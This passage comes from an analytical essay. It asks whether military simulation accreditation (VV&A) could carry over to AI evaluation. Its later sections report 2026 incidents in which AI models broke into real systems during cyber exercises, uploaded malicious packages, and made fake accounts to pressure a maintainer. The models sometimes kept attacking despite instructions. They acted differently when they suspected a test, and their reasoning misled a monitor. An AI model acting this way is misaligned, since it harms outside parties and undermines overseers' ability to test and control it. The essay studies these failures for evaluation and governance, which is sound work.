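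The number of weapons programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the drop came from programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than from staff cuts. DOT&E staff warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but GAO did not confirm any such case, as Military Times points out. The services' own test agencies can still refuse to accredit a simulation, but there are now fewer people above them to question a decision to accredit one.

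The Pentagon has reason to want faster development. GAO reported in 2025 that major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered a further reduction in test oversight as part of a plan to field weapons sooner. But GAO also compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine", because it often exposes problems that began with unrealistic plans. If those plans cause the delays, less oversight will leave the problems in place and make them harder to see.

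Outsiders now also have less information. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's annual reports, the main public record of both the F-35 simulator and the missile-defence models, from the office's website. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon said it removed the reports to strengthen operational security, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The reports were unclassified, and on 17 August anyone with the direct link could still open them on the site.

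### Finding errors, preventing premature use and predicting well

The process does find errors. In 1987 GAO found that comparisons with real equipment were missing. By 2016 a test agency was making them, and it caught radar models that were too optimistic. It's impossible to say what share of errors the process catches, because the records don't include the ones it misses. Errors that are found also don't always get fixed, as the debris models show.

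Accreditation has a worse record of preventing premature use. The F-35 programme waited for accreditation before running its scored trials, so the requirement worked in that narrow sense. But the Missile Defense Agency used unaccredited models in operational tests and still delivered the capabilities. The people receiving the equipment might never learn that a test agency had withheld accreditation.

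These two programmes may be worse than most. Pentagon officials told GAO that programmes under the normal acquisition rules accredit their models before operational assessments, whereas the Missile Defense Agency has special exemptions from those rules. Although this is the department's account of its own conduct, it is a reason not to treat missile defence as typical. Auditors also tend to examine expensive programmes that are already in trouble.

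In these audits and annual reports, neither GAO nor DOT&E measured whether accredited models predict better than unaccredited ones. To measure this, researchers would need predictions recorded at the time of accreditation, with stated uncertainty, and later live results under the same conditions. If modellers gave ranges they expected to be right 80% of the time, about 80% of the results should fall inside them. Researchers would also need a comparison with similar models that had not gone through accreditation, since a good record might only mean that officials accredit the easy cases.

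The available evidence is much weaker. In 2023 General Mark Kelly, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, told reporters that the F-35 simulator had "proven to be very accurate", but Breaking Defense reported no measurements to support this. The radar comparison shows that testers can identify some bad models, but not how the models that pass will perform.

Secrecy is one obstacle to a proper study. Another is that the military relies most on simulation where it can't run live tests, so it may only be able to check some predictions in a war. American ships and ground batteries helped defend Israel against Iranian missiles in 2025, and DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real engagements has been highly valuable for assessing the missile defence system and improving its software. The same data could show whether the models had predicted the results. Patriot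 batteries have also fought in Ukraine, but DOT&E does not have access to the Army's data on their performance.

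## Whether the process carries over to AI systems

An AI developer could borrow from VV&A in two ways. It could treat an AI system as the Pentagon treats a simulation, with specialists checking a given version and an official approving it for a stated use. Or it could apply VV&A to the artificial settings where testers try out AI systems, such as a simulated company network, and check how closely those settings resemble real use.

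The Pentagon already requires VV&A for simulated test environments, but it does not accredit AI models as if they were simulations. Comparing AI models to simulations is therefore an inference, and it has a weakness. A simulation of a radar represents the radar, but an AI system that writes code doesn't represent anything in that sense. Testers can only compare what the system does with what it ought to do, as they would with the radar itself. An official can still make the same form of accreditation decision for an AI system, approving one version for a written purpose, on stated evidence and with stated limits.

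### How the Pentagon tests AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of systems that use AI or act autonomously. It requires testers to evaluate an AI model as one component of a larger system, together with the people who operate it. Any simulation that supplements live data in these tests must go through the same VV&A as a simulation of a missile.

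The rules for the AI model itself resemble VV&A without using its name. Developers have one dataset for training the model, another for tuning it and a third that they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth dataset that the developers never see. This goes further than the rule against validating a simulation with its own training data, because the withheld set must also include examples unlike those in training. If developers trained an image recogniser on tanks in desert sunlight, the testers might add tanks in snow. Programmes must also supply a "model card" describing the model's capabilities, performance and limits. The card is similar to the list of uses and limits in an accreditation letter, but it does not approve the model for use.

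The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other advanced types of AI" until testing procedures for them mature. Yet it tells testers to plan for "hallucinations" and defines the word in its glossary. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing, which comes earlier, has similar difficulties. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

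### Two sets of incidents in 2026

General-purpose language models therefore fall outside the Pentagon's most detailed rules. Two investigations in 2026 illustrate how hard these models are to test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covered four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

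In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic first took such statements to reflect what the models believed, but later concluded that the reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. When its researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

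The other investigation concerned a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

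To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run. When the researchers interrupted to ask it directly, though, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. They then added an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

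Poor test security contributed to both sets of incidents. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

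### Stating the use in advance

Accreditation begins with a specific intended use, and a general-purpose model doesn't seem to have one. The same model can draft a letter, answer a medical question and look for flaws in software, and no one could list everything people will ask of it.

One option is to approve each deployment of an AI system separately, as VV&A already does for each use of a simulation. A hospital might approve one version of a model, with fixed instructions and no ability to change records, to summarise patients' notes for a doctor to check. Using the same model to recommend doses would need separate approval.

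Anthropic's tests support this approach, although Anthropic did not present them as an argument about accreditation. The models in its incidents ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products, as is usual in cyber evaluations. Anthropic later found that its products' cyberattack filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. An assessment of the model without safeguards therefore doesn't settle whether the product is acceptable, and approval of the product shouldn't cover anyone who runs the model without the filters.

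Even in an approved deployment, an AI agent can go beyond its intended use by itself, whereas a military simulation does so only when people misuse it, as in Cook's runway story. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly described its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When researchers replayed key moments, the model accessed or attacked the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

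Written limits worked for Opus 4.7, at least in those replays, but did not always work for Mythos 5 in the AISI experiment. An accreditation letter for a simulation only has to tell people the limits. Approving an AI agent would also require evidence that the agent keeps to them, or controls that stop it when it doesn't.

### Finding something to compare it with

For many tasks, testers have a good referent. They can run the code that a model writes, or compare its reading of an image with a label they know to be correct. A referent is much harder to find for abilities that no system has yet shown, or for situations that no tester has thought of. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release audits did not reveal the risk of misconduct this serious.

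Experts can certify the best available estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet, such as Cook's Mars lander. An AI developer could do the same, but the estimates would probably be worse. Engineers can calculate much of a lander's descent from known physics, while nobody has comparable laws for predicting how a more capable model will behave when it can't complete a task.

If a model does nothing harmful in 300 independent runs, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful behaviour at about 3/300, or 1%. Over a million similar tasks, that would still allow as many as 10,000 harmful acts. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of tasks, so a large number of trials helps only if the trials resemble real use. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how often the conditions that provoked misbehaviour in its models, such as impossible tasks, arise in deployment.

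Incidents at least provide live data. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests, much as engineers corrected their Airborne Laser models after firing the real laser. But Anthropic is also expanding its training, which can include rewarding a model for stopping when a task is impossible. A later model might pass the exercise because it was trained on similar tasks, so testers would need cases that the developers had not seen, like the Pentagon's withheld dataset.

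### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Every test differs somewhat from real use, as the Javelin's failures in soldiers' hands showed. An AI system may also detect that it is being tested and act differently as a result. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this can bias a test in either direction. A model may act more recklessly than it would in real use if it takes its surroundings for a simulation, or behave better if it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

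The AISI team put eight models through 100 simulated cyber scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were far lower for newer Anthropic models, at 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The newer models appeared to improve rapidly, but they also showed more awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. AISI could not determine how much of the fall in attacks came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

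A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influences it, so Anthropic examines internal activity as well. Its tools indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

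A small experiment suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also suspect a test when nobody mentions one, so testers can't correct its other results just by adding 27 percentage points.

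AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that its environment is simulated. That seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. Accreditation depends on good results, but good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, so testers may have enough evidence to refuse approval long before they have enough to grant it.

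### Validating the test environment

VV&A applies more directly to the test environment, because it is a simulation in the ordinary sense. The environment's referent is the real deployment, and its intended use is to predict how a given model will behave there. Testers could decide in advance how realistic the environment has to be, then compare it with records of real work.

AISI has already made one check of this kind. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) examined whether models could tell their simulated setting from real deployment. In VV&A terms this is only partial validation, because a model might not notice that a setting is artificial even when it leaves out whatever would cause trouble in practice.

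An environment's validity also depends on which model is being tested in it. In AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the July incident because the model was too aware of being in a simulation. In effect, the team accepted the replay as a test of Mythos 5 but not of GPT-6 Astra. An accreditation authority that followed the same logic would have to approve an environment again for each new model.

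Comparing two artificial environments doesn't settle which is more realistic. Anthropic built its own simulated exercise and found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both organisations ranked Mythos 5 worst, but their figures for the newer models differed widely, partly because they counted different things. Anthropic included faking an identity or deceiving someone, and its automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct. Both also used versions of Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the rest of the world, so their agreement about Mythos 5 is not fully independent. Testers would need data from monitored real use to find out how often the newer models would do such things in practice.

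### What an update does to an approval

A simulation's accreditation covers one version, which is why the F-35 simulator's 2023 approval no longer matches the aircraft's software. By the same principle, an updated AI model would start unapproved, and so would an old model with new tools or instructions. This rule is an inference from VV&A, but the 2026 tests suggest it would be prudent. The difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in peralice's experiment means that an update can change how testers should interpret their results, even if it improves the model's behavior.

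An update can also do harm that the usual tests don't detect. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and gave only one of them some early exercises in respecting boundaries. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The tests may have been too weak to detect the problem, as can happen when testing a simulation.

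Requiring full accreditation after every change could discourage developers from fixing known faults. Manual 5000.101 offers a compromise for the systems it covers. Each programme must set out in advance what will trigger new tests, watch for changes in the data the system receives and support a return to an earlier version if problems appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise argues that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main form of control. It favours staged deployment, live monitoring and "recurrent authorization", under which approvals would need regular renewal.

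All this depends on monitoring that works. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### Who can refuse

Outsiders already test some AI models before release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result alone doesn't show that OpenAI should have withheld the product. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate its incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight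 weeks. These arrangements produce independent evidence, but they don't give the testers an accreditation authority's power to refuse approval.

Anthropic supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", partly to give safety research time to keep up with what models can do. Governments could enforce this by letting an outside body block a release or training run.

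The largest companies might shape those powers to suit themselves. A large laboratory can afford outside testing more easily than a small rival, and it has an interest in which tests are chosen, just as a programme office has an interest in how testers judge its simulation. That is a good reason to keep the companies from setting the criteria or choosing the evaluators, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with them, because they have an even more direct interest in the result.

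An accreditation authority judges a finished version, whereas a government with the power to block training would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of earlier models. A power to block release would be closer to the military precedent, but the law would have to say what happens when a tester refuses approval. In the military case, the Missile Defense Agency delivered new capabilities despite missing accreditations, and a single order cut most of DOT&E's staff.
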